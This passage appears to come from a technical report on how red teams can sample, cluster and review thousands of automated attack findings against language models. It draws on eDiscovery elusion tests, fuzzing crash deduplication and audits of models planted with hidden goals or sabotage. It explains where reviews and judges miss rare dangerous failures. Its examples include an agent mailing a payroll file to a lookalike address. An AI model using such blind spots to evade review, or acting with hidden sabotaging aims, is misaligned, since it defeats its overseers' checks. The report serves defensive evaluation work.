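The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both require a random sample, and a set of medoids is not one. Suppose 100 clusters match 100 failure modes perfectly and a reviewer reads the 100 medoids. Every mode appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing formula puts the unseen share at 100%, although the true share is zero. The rule of three can instead set a limit that is too low. If all 100 medoids are mild, it puts the dangerous share at 3% at most, but if dangerous findings lie far from the cluster centres, the medoids would be mild at almost any dangerous share.

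A random sample of stored findings supports conclusions about that collection, but not about what the attacker will find next. *STADS* (2018) applies species statistics to software testing and cautions that test programs that learn from feedback can suddenly make many discoveries. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) use the term "adaptive bias" for the rise in the probability of discovering a particular error during the search. According to the review of earlier work in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), older estimates ignored this bias and significantly underestimated the risk from undiscovered bugs. Attacking models that adapt to the tested model's replies probably create the same problem.

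### Overall rates from unequal clusters

Reviewers who read random members of every cluster can estimate the severe share of the whole run, but they have to weight each cluster by its size. If cluster *h* contains *N*ₕ of the *N* findings, and *x*ₕ of the *r*ₕ members read are severe, the stratified estimate is

Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × (*x*ₕ / *r*ₕ)

Suppose one cluster has 9,000 findings and another has 1,000, and reviewers read 100 from each. They rate as severe one finding from the large cluster and 40 from the small one. Pooling the two samples gives a severe rate of 41 in 200, or 20.5%. The stratified estimate, which weights each cluster's rate by its size, is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

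The 4.9% is a share of one attacker's findings. If the attacker had produced equal numbers of both kinds, the estimate would have been 20.5%, even though the tested model was the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly affect the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

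*ASPIRE* (2026), a system for red-teaming AI agents, measures how much a few easy vulnerabilities dominate the search. One of its metrics, the Gini-Simpson index, is the chance that two randomly chosen findings belong to different categories. The 9,000 to 1,000 split above gives an index of 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an even split. A low index is a sign that the cluster sizes reflect the attacker's habits more than the variety of failures. To estimate how often users will encounter a failure, reviewers would need to replace the cluster sizes with data on how people use the model.

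### Reading more in some clusters

The simplest remedy is to read more findings from clusters that are varied or where a missed failure would do the most harm. Reading 30 findings instead of three from the cluster of 500 lowers the chance of missing all five dangerous ones from 97% to 73%, but takes an hour and a half instead of nine minutes. This is worthwhile for a few clusters on dangerous subjects, but would take 150 hours for 100 clusters.

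Survey statisticians usually divide the readings in proportion to each cluster's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. In the two-cluster example, this rule would move 29 of the 200 readings from the small cluster to the large one. However, the rule is meant to minimise the error in the overall rate, not to find a rare failure. It also requires knowing how much the verdicts vary within each cluster, and a cluster whose first three verdicts agree will look uniform even if it isn't.

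If reviewers read every finding in the small clusters and every noise point, they can't miss a failure there through sampling. Reading fifty clusters of ten findings takes 25 hours, at three minutes per finding. Full reading helps only if the algorithm has separated the rare failure from the other findings. Reviewers who sample the large clusters could still miss one grouped with hundreds of mild findings.

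### A severity score for every finding

A language model can score every finding for severity, and reviewers can then read the highest-scoring findings from any cluster. Reading the top 300 takes as long as reading three representatives from each of 100 clusters, and the chance that reviewers read a dangerous finding in a large cluster no longer depends on the cluster's size.

The chance that the top 300 contains none of the dangerous findings depends on whether the judge's mistakes are independent. Suppose there are five dangerous findings, and the judge puts a dangerous finding in the top 300 four times out of five. If its mistakes are independent, it misses all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if the five use the same disguise, the judge may well miss either all of them or none, in which case the chance of missing all five is 20%.

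There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Anthropic's test of its pre-release audit is somewhat encouraging, because reading high-scoring transcripts revealed signs of two sabotaging models. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores the severity of vulnerabilities and estimates the false-positive rate by having experts audit a stratified sample. Such an audit catches exaggerated findings, but the experts would also have to read findings with low severity scores to catch underrated ones.

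Severity scores are least useful when the severity judge and the clustering program miss the same detail. Suppose an AI agent emails a payroll file to an address that differs by one letter from the manager's. A model summarises the record as "the agent emailed the file as requested". The clustering program embeds the summary and groups the finding with harmless emails, and a severity judge that reads the same summary gives it a low score. Ranking by severity then moves the finding to the bottom of the list, where reviewers are less likely to read it than if they chose findings at random.

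Having the judge score the full record, with instructions about consequences, removes this cause. Using a different model may also help, though separate systems can still overlook the same things. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) recounts how the organisers of the TREC Legal Track, a research competition in document search, sampled documents that every team had classified as irrelevant, in case all the teams had overlooked the same relevant ones.

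Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that an estimate of how much a search found is valid only if the people checking it make their decisions independently of the search. By that standard, a judge that reads the clustering program's summaries cannot validate the clusters. A person would have to read original records, including some that both the judge and the clustering program classed as mild.

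### Checking the unread remainder

Lawyers have a standard way to make such a check. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for the relevant ones. In an elusion test, the lawyers then read a random sample of the documents that the search left behind. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as

FN / (FN + TN)

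where FN is the number of relevant documents among those left behind and TN is the number of irrelevant ones. A red team could draw its sample from the unread findings that label propagation marked as mild. Elusion would then be the share of them that are actually severe.

The test is good at catching common mistakes. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, used a version of it on 591 papers that its screening had excluded. A second reader checked 122 of them, including at least two from each of 41 exclusion categories, and found seven that belonged in the review. The paper estimates that about 21 more remained among the 469 that nobody re-read. A red team that checked at least two findings from every cluster would cover small clusters as well as large ones.

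Rare mistakes are much harder to catch. If reviewers sample 300 of 9,700 unread findings and none is severe, nearly 100 severe ones could remain. To rule out ten or more severe findings, reviewers would have to read about 2,500, which takes 125 hours. Lawyers often read samples of that size. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample of 2,399 became a convention because it estimates elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

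Even a sample of this size can mislead. In a patent dispute over portable fans, Deal Genius produced 54 emails and then sampled 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents left behind. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. In his order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), Favro, the court-appointed special master, applied that rate to the 662,502 documents by then left behind and calculated that about 530 relevant ones were still missing. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the statistical range around that estimate is wide, from about 70 to 2,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" the accuracy of estimates from such samples.

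One more search, using two people's names, then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. This was to be expected, because a random sample of 2,397 from 590,000 has about an 89% chance of missing all 28, but Favro took it as a reason to doubt the elusion test. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another targeted search. Similarly, if the random check turns up one severe finding, red-teamers could search the whole collection for others that resemble it.

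Repeating the test until it passes makes the result too optimistic, as Lewis and colleagues explain. Suppose 1% of a very large remainder is severe, and reviewers accept the review if they read 300 random items from the remainder and find nothing severe. A single test has about a 5% chance of passing. If they run ten tests with new samples and don't improve the review, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reviewers should therefore fix the number of tests in advance or use a stopping rule that accounts for repetition.

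Lewis and colleagues provide one such rule. Reviewers first collect a random set of relevant documents, then continue the main search until it has found a specified number of them. For example, a search that finds every document in a set of 14 has, with 95% confidence, found at least 80% of all relevant documents. The set is hard to assemble when relevant documents are rare. In one test category with a prevalence of 0.24%, finding each relevant document meant reading an average of 410 irrelevant ones. If severe findings were that rare, a red team would need to read about 5,750 findings to collect 14 severe ones.

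A U.S. federal court order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (N.D. Ill. 2018), shows how to make the check more independent. When the parties used software to select documents, the order required random samples of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Each group was weighted by its size, as in the stratified estimate, to estimate how many relevant documents the search had found. Sampling only the documents left behind can make a search look too successful, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out. For red teams, sampling the two reviewed groups would also reveal mistakes in the human verdicts.

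The order also told the parties to consider whether the missed documents were new and important, as well as how many there were. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, argues that a search can miss many documents without missing any information. He took nearly 12 million web pages in 64 topics, the rarest of which appeared on about one page in 714,000, and shuffled them 2,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, all 64 topics appeared within the first 18.4% of the pages.

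A red team that wants one example of each failure mode may therefore need to read only a modest share of the findings. But the rarest topic in Roitblat's calculation had about 17 pages, while a failure mode with only one finding has an 18.4% chance of appearing in an 18.4% sample. The calculation also does not account for a topic's importance, and two findings on the same topic can differ greatly in severity.

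### Adaptive search for rare categories

Reviewers can use each verdict to decide what to read next. Pelleg and Moore, in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004), developed a method for astronomers, who want to find a few extraordinary objects among many images that are odd only because of a passing satellite or a faulty sensor. The method fits a statistical model that divides the data into groups, then takes the worst-fitting members of each group in turn. A person labels them, the program refits the model using the labels, and the cycle repeats.

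In a collection of 1.4 million sky objects, 250 labels were enough to find an example of the smallest class, which had 24 members. Labeling at random would have taken about 58,000 labels on average. Searching within each group helped because a small class may look ordinary against the whole collection but odd inside the group that has absorbed it. A dangerous finding in a large, mild cluster could likewise look ordinary among all the findings but odd within its cluster.

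He and Carbonell, in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (2007), look instead for places where the density of the data changes sharply, which may be the edge of a small, tight group. Their method estimates how many members a rare class has and uses that to set a radius. It counts the neighbours of each record within the radius and asks a person to label the record whose count most exceeds that of a record nearby. If the label is not new, it looks for density changes over a wider area. They compared the number of labels needed to see every class at least once:

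| Data | Records | Classes | Smallest class | He and Carbonell | Pelleg and Moore | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 4,177 | 20 | 0.34% | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle (spacecraft data) | 4,515 | 7 | 0.13% | 87 | 140 | 512 |

Adaptive search helps most when the target is rare. *Learning to Detect Interesting Anomalies* (2022) found that adaptive search beat random selection in every case, but by less when anomalies made up about 11% of the data than when they made up 1–2%. Astronomers still use expert feedback to guide such searches. *SNAD* (2026), which describes one such project, stresses that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. Expert feedback also suits red teaming, where a reviewer's verdicts can steer the search towards harm.

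But how the records are chosen matters a great deal. Pelleg and Moore found that asking about the most ambiguous records, a popular strategy, did worse than choosing at random on simulated data, because those records lay between groups that were already known. On the noisy Abalone data, choosing at random seemed the best strategy in the long run, better even than their own method. A method by He and Carbonell did much better on the same data, but it needs the number of classes and the approximate size of each in advance. Small errors in the sizes made little difference, but a red team looking for unknown failures would not have even rough figures.

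He and Carbonell also assume that members of a rare class lie close together. Five dangerous findings that share a technique might do so, but a single finding creates no dense region to detect. These experiments used numerical measurements with 7 to 33 features, not embeddings of model transcripts. If the embedding places a dangerous finding among mild ones, neither method will prioritize it until a person's label shows that something there is different.

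Adaptive readings also can't be used for the rule of three or the Good-Turing estimate, because they are chosen to favour unusual findings. A team with time for 300 readings could choose 200 adaptively or by severity and draw the other 100 at random from the whole collection. If none of those 100 is dangerous, the upper limit on the share of dangerous findings in the run is 3%, compared with 1% if all 300 had been drawn at random and none was dangerous.

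## Tests on software crashes, where the true causes are known

A red team that sorts 10,000 findings into 100 clusters usually can't check whether the clusters match the causes, because nobody knows the causes, but software testers often can. Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, until it crashes or breaks some other rule. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "bug oracle" for the program that decides whether a run broke a rule. The oracle corresponds to the judge in automated red teaming, and each crashing input corresponds to a finding. Fuzzers also trigger the same bug many times, so their users have to work out which of thousands of crashes share a cause.

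Unlike most red-team findings, a crash can be traced to its cause once a developer has repaired the program. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) defines a bug by its repair. Inputs that crash the original program but not the repaired one belong to the same bug, as long as the repair fixes only one thing. Researchers can then cluster the crashes without using the repairs, and score the clusters by how well they match the bugs.

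The labels take a lot of work to produce. For *Igor*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) spent about 30 person-days labelling 254,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs. Generating those inputs had taken 58.7 years of processor time.

### Sampling from clusters and ranking by distance

*Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles* (Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski, 2001) reports an early test of clustering as a way to find failures among a program's ordinary runs. The researchers clustered records of what the program did in each run and checked samples from the clusters. This was more effective than simple random sampling, and adaptive sampling from the clusters worked best. However, their task was to tell failed runs from successful ones. In red teaming, the judge has already tried to do that, and the reviewers need to know how many different failures there are.

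Chen, Groce and colleagues took up that problem in 2013 in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, which gives the numbers behind their decision to abandon clustering for farthest-first selection. They fuzzed old versions of GCC, a C compiler, and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, because developers had already fixed most of the bugs in those versions. The fuzzers produced 6,402 failing tests from 74 bugs, and some bugs came up thousands of times more often than others.

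The team then counted how many tests a developer would have to read to see every bug. For the 11 bugs that crashed GCC, this took 491 tests in random order and 15 in farthest-first order. For the 35 bugs that made GCC silently produce wrong code, it took 1,204 tests in random order and 460 in farthest-first order. For SpiderMonkey's 28 bugs, random order took 4.6 times as many tests as farthest-first order. A developer who read only the first 15 SpiderMonkey tests would see 11 bugs in farthest-first order and about five in random order.

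Clustering did much worse. Chen and colleagues used X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself, and read the test nearest each cluster's centre. This missed at least 15 of the 35 wrong-code bugs and at least three of the 28 SpiderMonkey bugs, no matter how they described the tests to the algorithm. The result fits their suspicion that clustering smooths over outliers. Clustering did best where the tail of rare bugs was shortest and worst where it was longest.

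These speed-ups come from the best of many distance measures, and identifying the best one required the true labels. A red team without labels would have to guess. Almost any guess would have worked for GCC crashes, because 58 of the 63 distance measures revealed every bug within 90 tests, but for SpiderMonkey, seven were worse than random order.

One of the riskier measures for SpiderMonkey compared only the error output. The 28 bugs produced 300 different outputs, and only four bugs had an output that identified them. Ranking by output did very well for the first 50 tests, but the next 50 revealed no new bugs. The best measure for SpiderMonkey combined the text of the test with the output. Red-teamers who embed only the prompts, as Perez and colleagues did, leave out the output.

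Before ranking the tests, the team ran a program that shortens each one by deleting pieces as long as the test still fails. The average SpiderMonkey test shrank from more than 100 kilobytes to 68 bytes. Without this step, even with the best measure, it took 2,276 of the 2,603 tests to show every bug, and many measures were worse than random order overall. Red-teamers could shorten adversarial prompts the same way, which would remove much of the padding and changed wording that make near-copies look different.

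Shortening a test can also change which bug it triggers, as happened with 23% of the shortened SpiderMonkey tests. If a judge records only whether the tested model misbehaved, a prompt that elicited a working poison recipe could be shortened to one that elicits only an insult. Red-teamers who shorten prompts should therefore keep the originals and check that the shortened versions still cause the same kind of harm.

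Farthest-first selection can also use earlier reviews. Chen and colleagues started the ranking from up to five examples of each bug a developer already knew about, so similar tests ranked lower. In SpiderMonkey, this revealed new bugs faster than deleting the known examples and ranking the rest.

### How stack hashes split and merge bugs

Most fuzzing tools use a cruder method than clustering. When a program crashes, it leaves a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running and which function called which. The tool computes a short code, called a stack hash, from the last few functions on the list, usually three to five, and treats two crashes with the same hash as duplicates.

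Klees and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. A function called *format* damages a piece of text and passes it to *prepare*, which passes it to *output*, where the program crashes. Two other functions, *f* and *g*, both call *format*. If the hash covers three functions, every crash from this bug gets the same hash. If it covers five, crashes that came through *f* and *g* get different hashes, so the bug is counted twice. If it covers only two, any other function that damages the text before calling *prepare* will produce the same hash, so its crashes will be grouped with this bug.

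To see how often this happens, they fuzzed cxxfilt, a small utility that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable. They built 812 later versions, one for each relevant change to the code, and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on every version. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, had classed all of these inputs as unique because they took different paths through the code, but nine repairs stopped nearly all of the crashes.

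Stack hashing came much closer to the true number of bugs than AFL had, but it still produced 595 hashes for nine bugs. The table shows six of the bugs, labeled with the letters Klees and colleagues gave them.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with crashes from another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
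| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bug B would waste a developer's time, because it looks like 362 bugs. Bug G is more worrying, because it caused only two crashes and both have hashes shared with other bugs. A tool that keeps one crash per hash can therefore delete all the evidence of G. Overall, about 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug.

Random sampling would not have helped much either, because bugs B, D and E caused 98% of the crashes. A random sample of 300 has only about a 1% chance of including either crash from G. Some bugs never reached the sorting stage. Every fuzzing run found B, D and E, but no run found all nine.

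Newer research still relies on similar shortcuts. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for software bugs, identifies a crash by the type of fault and up to three function names. The paper acknowledges that this may count one defect several times. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error in the software of a small electronic device. Two separate bugs could each overwrite the same pointer in memory, and the program later crashed at the same place in either case, so a tool that sorts crashes by location would merge them. Sorting red-team findings by consequence could likewise merge findings that have different causes.

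### Scoring a clustering against the truth

Researchers usually score a clustering with three numbers. In their formulas, *N* is the total number of findings, *L* is the set of findings with a particular true cause, *C* is a cluster, and |*L* ∩ *C*| is the number of findings in both *L* and *C*.

Purity = (1/*N*) Σ max |*L* ∩ *C*|, where the sum runs over the clusters and the maximum over the causes

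Inverse purity = (1/*N*) Σ max |*L* ∩ *C*|, where the sum runs over the causes and the maximum over the clusters

Purity falls when clusters mix causes, and inverse purity falls when a cause is spread over several clusters. Either is easy to maximise on its own, since giving every finding its own cluster produces 100% purity and putting everything into one cluster produces 100% inverse purity.

The F-measure combines precision and recall. For a given cause and cluster, precision *P* is the share of the cluster's findings that have the cause, and recall *R* is the share of the cause's findings that are in the cluster. Each cause's score is its highest value of 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) across all clusters. The F-measure is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of findings each cause has.

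That weighting hides rare failures. Suppose 9,980 findings share a mild cause, 20 share a serious one, and the algorithm puts all 10,000 in one cluster. Purity is 99.8%, inverse purity is 100% and the F-measure is 99.7%. A reviewer who reads three random members has a 99.4% chance of seeing only mild ones.

Herter and colleagues also report two scores for each bug that do not depend on how many crashes it caused. A bug's overcounting score is the number of clusters that contain any of its crashes, minus one. Its undercounting score is the number of other bugs that share at least one cluster with it. In the example above, the serious cause has an undercounting score of one, which shows the problem that the other three measures miss. But the score doesn't show which bug dominates the cluster, and a single stray crash raises it as much as a complete merger. For red-teaming, it may be more useful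 to measure simply the share of causes that a reviewer would see after reading the chosen representatives, which in the example is probably one out of two.

### GPTrace

GPTrace, the system that Herter and colleagues built, is the closest of these methods to what red teams do, because it clusters embeddings of text. For each crash it collects three texts:

- the full stack trace
- a shorter stack trace without the values passed to each function
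- a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, with its own copy of the stack trace removed

An embedding model turns each text into a vector. GPTrace scales each vector to length one and adds the three together, so that no text dominates because of its vector's length:

*v* = Σ *v*ₜ / ‖*v*ₜ‖

where *t* runs over the three texts. Adding the vectors strengthens any feature that appears in more than one text, and it keeps the result shorter than joining them end to end would.

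GPTrace filters HDBSCAN's groupings by quality before applying its preference for fewer clusters. It scores each grouping from −1 to 1 by how dense its clusters are compared with the gaps between them, and keeps up to ten groupings within 20% of the best score. It then keeps only those whose persistence, the range of distances over which a grouping remains intact, is also within 20% of the best. These steps don't require knowing the true causes, so a red team could choose a threshold in the same way.

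Herter and colleagues tested GPTrace on the labelled crashes from Jiang and colleagues. They merged duplicate labels and dropped crashes that no longer occurred, which left about 327,000 crashes from 50 bugs in 14 programs. They compared GPTrace with three other tools. Crashwalk groups crashes with the same stack hash. DeFault groups them by the pieces of code most closely associated with crashing. Igor first looks for a shorter path through the program that still triggers the crash, then clusters the paths by similarity. They also tried GPTrace with k-means in place of HDBSCAN. In the table, the number of clusters is the total for all 14 programs and the other figures are averages.

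| Method | Clusters (50 bugs) | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure | Overcounting | Undercounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% | 94% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPTrace with k-means | 63 | 93% | 93% | 89% | not reported | not reported |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% | 76% | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% | 82% | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% | 72% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

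GPTrace reduces the number of clusters to read by a factor of 16 compared with Crashwalk, and mixes bugs only slightly more. This is strong evidence that embeddings can group failures by cause when the texts describe the failure in detail. DeFault and Igor produce even fewer clusters, but mostly because they merge different bugs. The DeFault figures come from Herter and colleagues' own version, because the original code was not public.

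K-means made too few clusters for some programs and too many for others. It put the crashes from six bugs in the program char2svg into two clusters, and split the crashes from the only bug in exif into 20. But it was clearly better than HDBSCAN on one program, the sound converter sox. GPTrace, which uses HDBSCAN, split a common sox bug and got an inverse purity of 56%, while k-means got 99% and mixed almost no crashes from different bugs.

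The number of clusters is weak evidence of whether they are right. Jiang and colleagues reported 48 clusters for 39 bugs in their own test of Igor, and Igor produced 40 clusters for 50 bugs in the GPTrace comparison. Both counts look reasonable, but Igor's purity on char2svg was only 33% in the GPTrace comparison.

GPTrace's average purity of 98% includes four programs, out of 14, that had only one bug, so any grouping would have scored 100% on them. The average over the other ten is still about 97%. Herter and colleagues conclude that developers can read one crash from each cluster without missing a bug. That follows only where purity is exactly 100%, and they round their figures to whole percentages. Where they report 100%, developers could still miss a bug that caused up to one crash in 200.

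They also suggest that a developer who starts with the larger clusters will probably see every bug before reaching the small ones, which mostly contain duplicates. This may be true of their collection, but it would have been bad advice for cxxfilt, where bug G caused two of the 57,142 crashes. A red team looking for rare failures would do better to read the small clusters early.

### Two programs where GPTrace did poorly

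GPTrace's purity was below 99% on only two programs. On tiffcp, which copies image files, it produced six clusters for six bugs, but purity was 85%. On xmllint, which checks XML files, it produced 22 clusters for eight bugs, with a purity of 83% and an F-measure of 68%.

Crashwalk's results suggest why. It groups crashes only if their stack traces have the same hash, but its purity was also 85% on tiffcp and 84% on xmllint, where it made 825 clusters. So about 15% of the crashes in each program must have shared a hash with a larger number of crashes from a different bug. A better clustering algorithm can't separate crashes whose records are the same. Some of the apparent mixing may also come from mistaken labels, since Herter and colleagues had to remove one tiffcp label whose inputs all appeared under two others.

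The same limit probably applies to red-team summaries that omit the decisive detail, such as the wrong address on an email. Reviewers would need to put more of the original record into the embedding. Igor, which records the program's path instead of its stack trace, reached 89% on tiffcp but 70% on xmllint.

The xmllint results also show that the F-measure can be misleading. When Herter and colleagues replaced the embedding model with either of two others, the algorithm put every xmllint crash into a single cluster. A developer who read one crash from that cluster would see only one of the eight bugs. Purity was still 79%, because one bug had caused 79% of the crashes. The F-measure was 74%, higher than for the 22 clusters that separated some of the bugs.

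### Whether an overlooked bug resurfaces

Herter and colleagues argue that an overlooked bug will turn up in a later round, and the example of 9,980 mild and 20 serious findings shows why this argument is stronger than it may sound. If these were crashes, a developer might read one mild crash, repair its cause and run all 10,000 inputs again. Only the 20 serious cases would still crash, so they must have a different cause, and reading any of them would reveal it. This would work even if the clustering were useless, because the repair itself separates the causes.

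But someone has to repair the first bug before running the fuzzer again. According to *Fuzzers Need Taming*, this is easy for a small project and "completely impractical" for a large one, which may have thousands of open bugs at any time. In November 2012, Chen and colleagues counted 2,403 open bugs of at least normal severity in GCC's database, half of which were more than about two years old. A serious bug in the same cluster as one of these could stay hidden for as long.

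Keeping the old crashes also matters, because a rare bug may not reappear in the fuzzer's next run. A bug that causes one crash per run on average has about a 37% chance of causing none in the next run, assuming that the crashes occur independently.

The argument fails for a single decision about whether to release a language model, because there is no later round. If the developer has time for several rounds of changes before the release, the argument partly holds. Red-teamers could keep every finding, rerun all the prompts after each change, and cluster only the ones that still work.

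Repeating a prompt is less reliable than repeating a crash, however, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works one time in ten, there is a 90% chance that a single repeat will fail and the attack will look fixed. Red-teamers would have to repeat it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work again. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* counts a crash only if it happens in all three of three attempts. An attack that works one time in ten would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting that rule.

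### What carries over to language models

Changes to a language model are also much less specific than repairs to a program. A developer can often fix a bug by adding a few lines, such as a check on the length of an input. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change its answers to many others, so two failures that disappear together may have had different causes. A failure that persists is more informative. If most of a cluster stops working after a change but a few members still work, those few differ from the rest in some way that matters, and a person should read them.

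*FuzzerAid* (Kallingal Joshy and Le, 2022) describes one of the most accurate methods for sorting crashes, which does most of its grouping without measuring similarity. The method takes one crash and cuts the program down to the few statements needed to reproduce it. It then runs the other crashing inputs on this small program and groups those that crash it too. In a test on 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs, it grouped 99.1% correctly and put none in the wrong bug's group. The method is hard to copy for language models because they have no separate statements to delete, so red-teamers usually have to rely on similarity.

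Similarity between red-team transcripts is probably also a weaker sign of a shared cause than similarity between crash reports. A stack trace shows the function where the program crashed, and an AddressSanitizer report gives the type of error. A red-team transcript contains the attack and the reply but nothing comparable about why the model complied. Clustering red-team findings will therefore probably score lower than GPTrace did on crashes. Herter and colleagues add that their embedding models had probably seen information about these well-known programs in training, so even crashes in unfamiliar software might be harder to group.

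Crashes are also cleaner data than red-team findings, since a program either crashes or doesn't. A language-model judge can report failures that never happened, and these have no true cause for a cluster to match.

Causes seem to be unevenly distributed in language model failures, as they are in software crashes. A few bugs caused most of the crashes in GCC, SpiderMonkey and cxxfilt, and one trick with the word "invisible" dominated the questions from one of the attackers that Perez and colleagues trained. Where a few causes dominate, the argument against reading only the central members of large clusters should also apply to language models.

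These studies either score a bug by how many crashes it caused or count every bug equally, so they do not measure whether the bugs that clustering missed were serious. The 15 or more wrong-code bugs that clustering missed in GCC could all have been trivial, or they could have included the worst bug in the collection.

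## Tests on language models with planted or known failures

Fixing a software bug can show which crashes it caused. Language models have no equivalent, so researchers who want to test a method against a known answer have to supply that answer themselves. Some plant a fault in a model and check whether an audit finds it. Others take questions that people have already sorted by subject and check whether an automated method can identify the subjects the model gets wrong.

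Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes an early use of planted behaviours. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four teams investigated the model without being told the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such tests, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation. Planting behaviours lets researchers count what an audit missed, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

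### Known patterns in a model's mistakes

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested how well automated methods recover patterns in a model's wrong answers. They used two collections of questions with human labels. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, labels each question by subject, and they took its maths and health sections. MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with the skill it requires. For each label they calculated two numbers:

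coverage = wrong answers with the label / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers with the label / right answers with the label

A label counted as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one in three of the questions with that label wrong.

Four methods then had to describe the patterns without access to the labels. Direct prompting, the simplest, means giving GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they have in common. D5 also gives GPT-4o correctly answered questions for contrast. IntegrAI clusters the embeddings of the questions, has a language model describe each cluster, and refines the description using similar questions from outside the cluster. Mapper Graphs divides the embeddings into small overlapping groups and merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the product of coverage and error ratio.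 GPT-4o then describes the resulting groups.

Another model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The table shows the average of the best matches. Stringham and colleagues consider descriptions that score 4 detailed enough to be useful, while those that score 3 often leave out something important.

| Tested model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompt | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
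|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet, school maths | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus, school maths | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku, school maths | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

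The direct prompt, which uses no clustering, beat IntegrAI in five of the seven tests and tied with it in one. But Mapper Graphs also clusters embeddings, and it got both the highest and lowest scores in the table. The results are therefore stronger evidence against IntegrAI than against clustering in general.

No method produced a strong match for virology, one of the health subjects. The closest description was "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms", which would fit much of medicine. The methods also did poorly on GPT-4o, which had only one known pattern, covering 11% of its errors. A single pattern among scattered errors is closer to what a red team looks for than the MMLU maths case, where five patterns cover every error.

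Adding the tested model's written reasoning to the methods' input raised some scores and lowered others. In some of the school maths tests where scores fell, the descriptions had shifted from mathematical concepts to general remarks about how complex the problems were. Comparing more of the record can therefore make results worse if the extra text is mostly about something else.

The experiment was easier than red teaming because the researchers gave D5 and IntegrAI the number of patterns to look for and deliberately chose common patterns. They also set IntegrAI's minimum cluster size to 3% of the data, so a run of 10,000 findings could not produce a cluster for any failure mode with fewer than 300.

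Stringham and colleagues also tested whether people can use such descriptions. Twenty participants predicted whether a model would get certain questions right, read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then predicted again on the same questions. Eighteen improved, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group that did not read the descriptions. An earlier study found that similar teaching did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help, but someone can know that a model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer.

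The participants also applied the descriptions too widely. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The researchers suspect that participants matched these questions to a description of sociology, a subject the model was good at. Reviewers who have read a few mild examples from a cluster could make the same mistake with findings that only resemble those examples.

### Known topics in conversations

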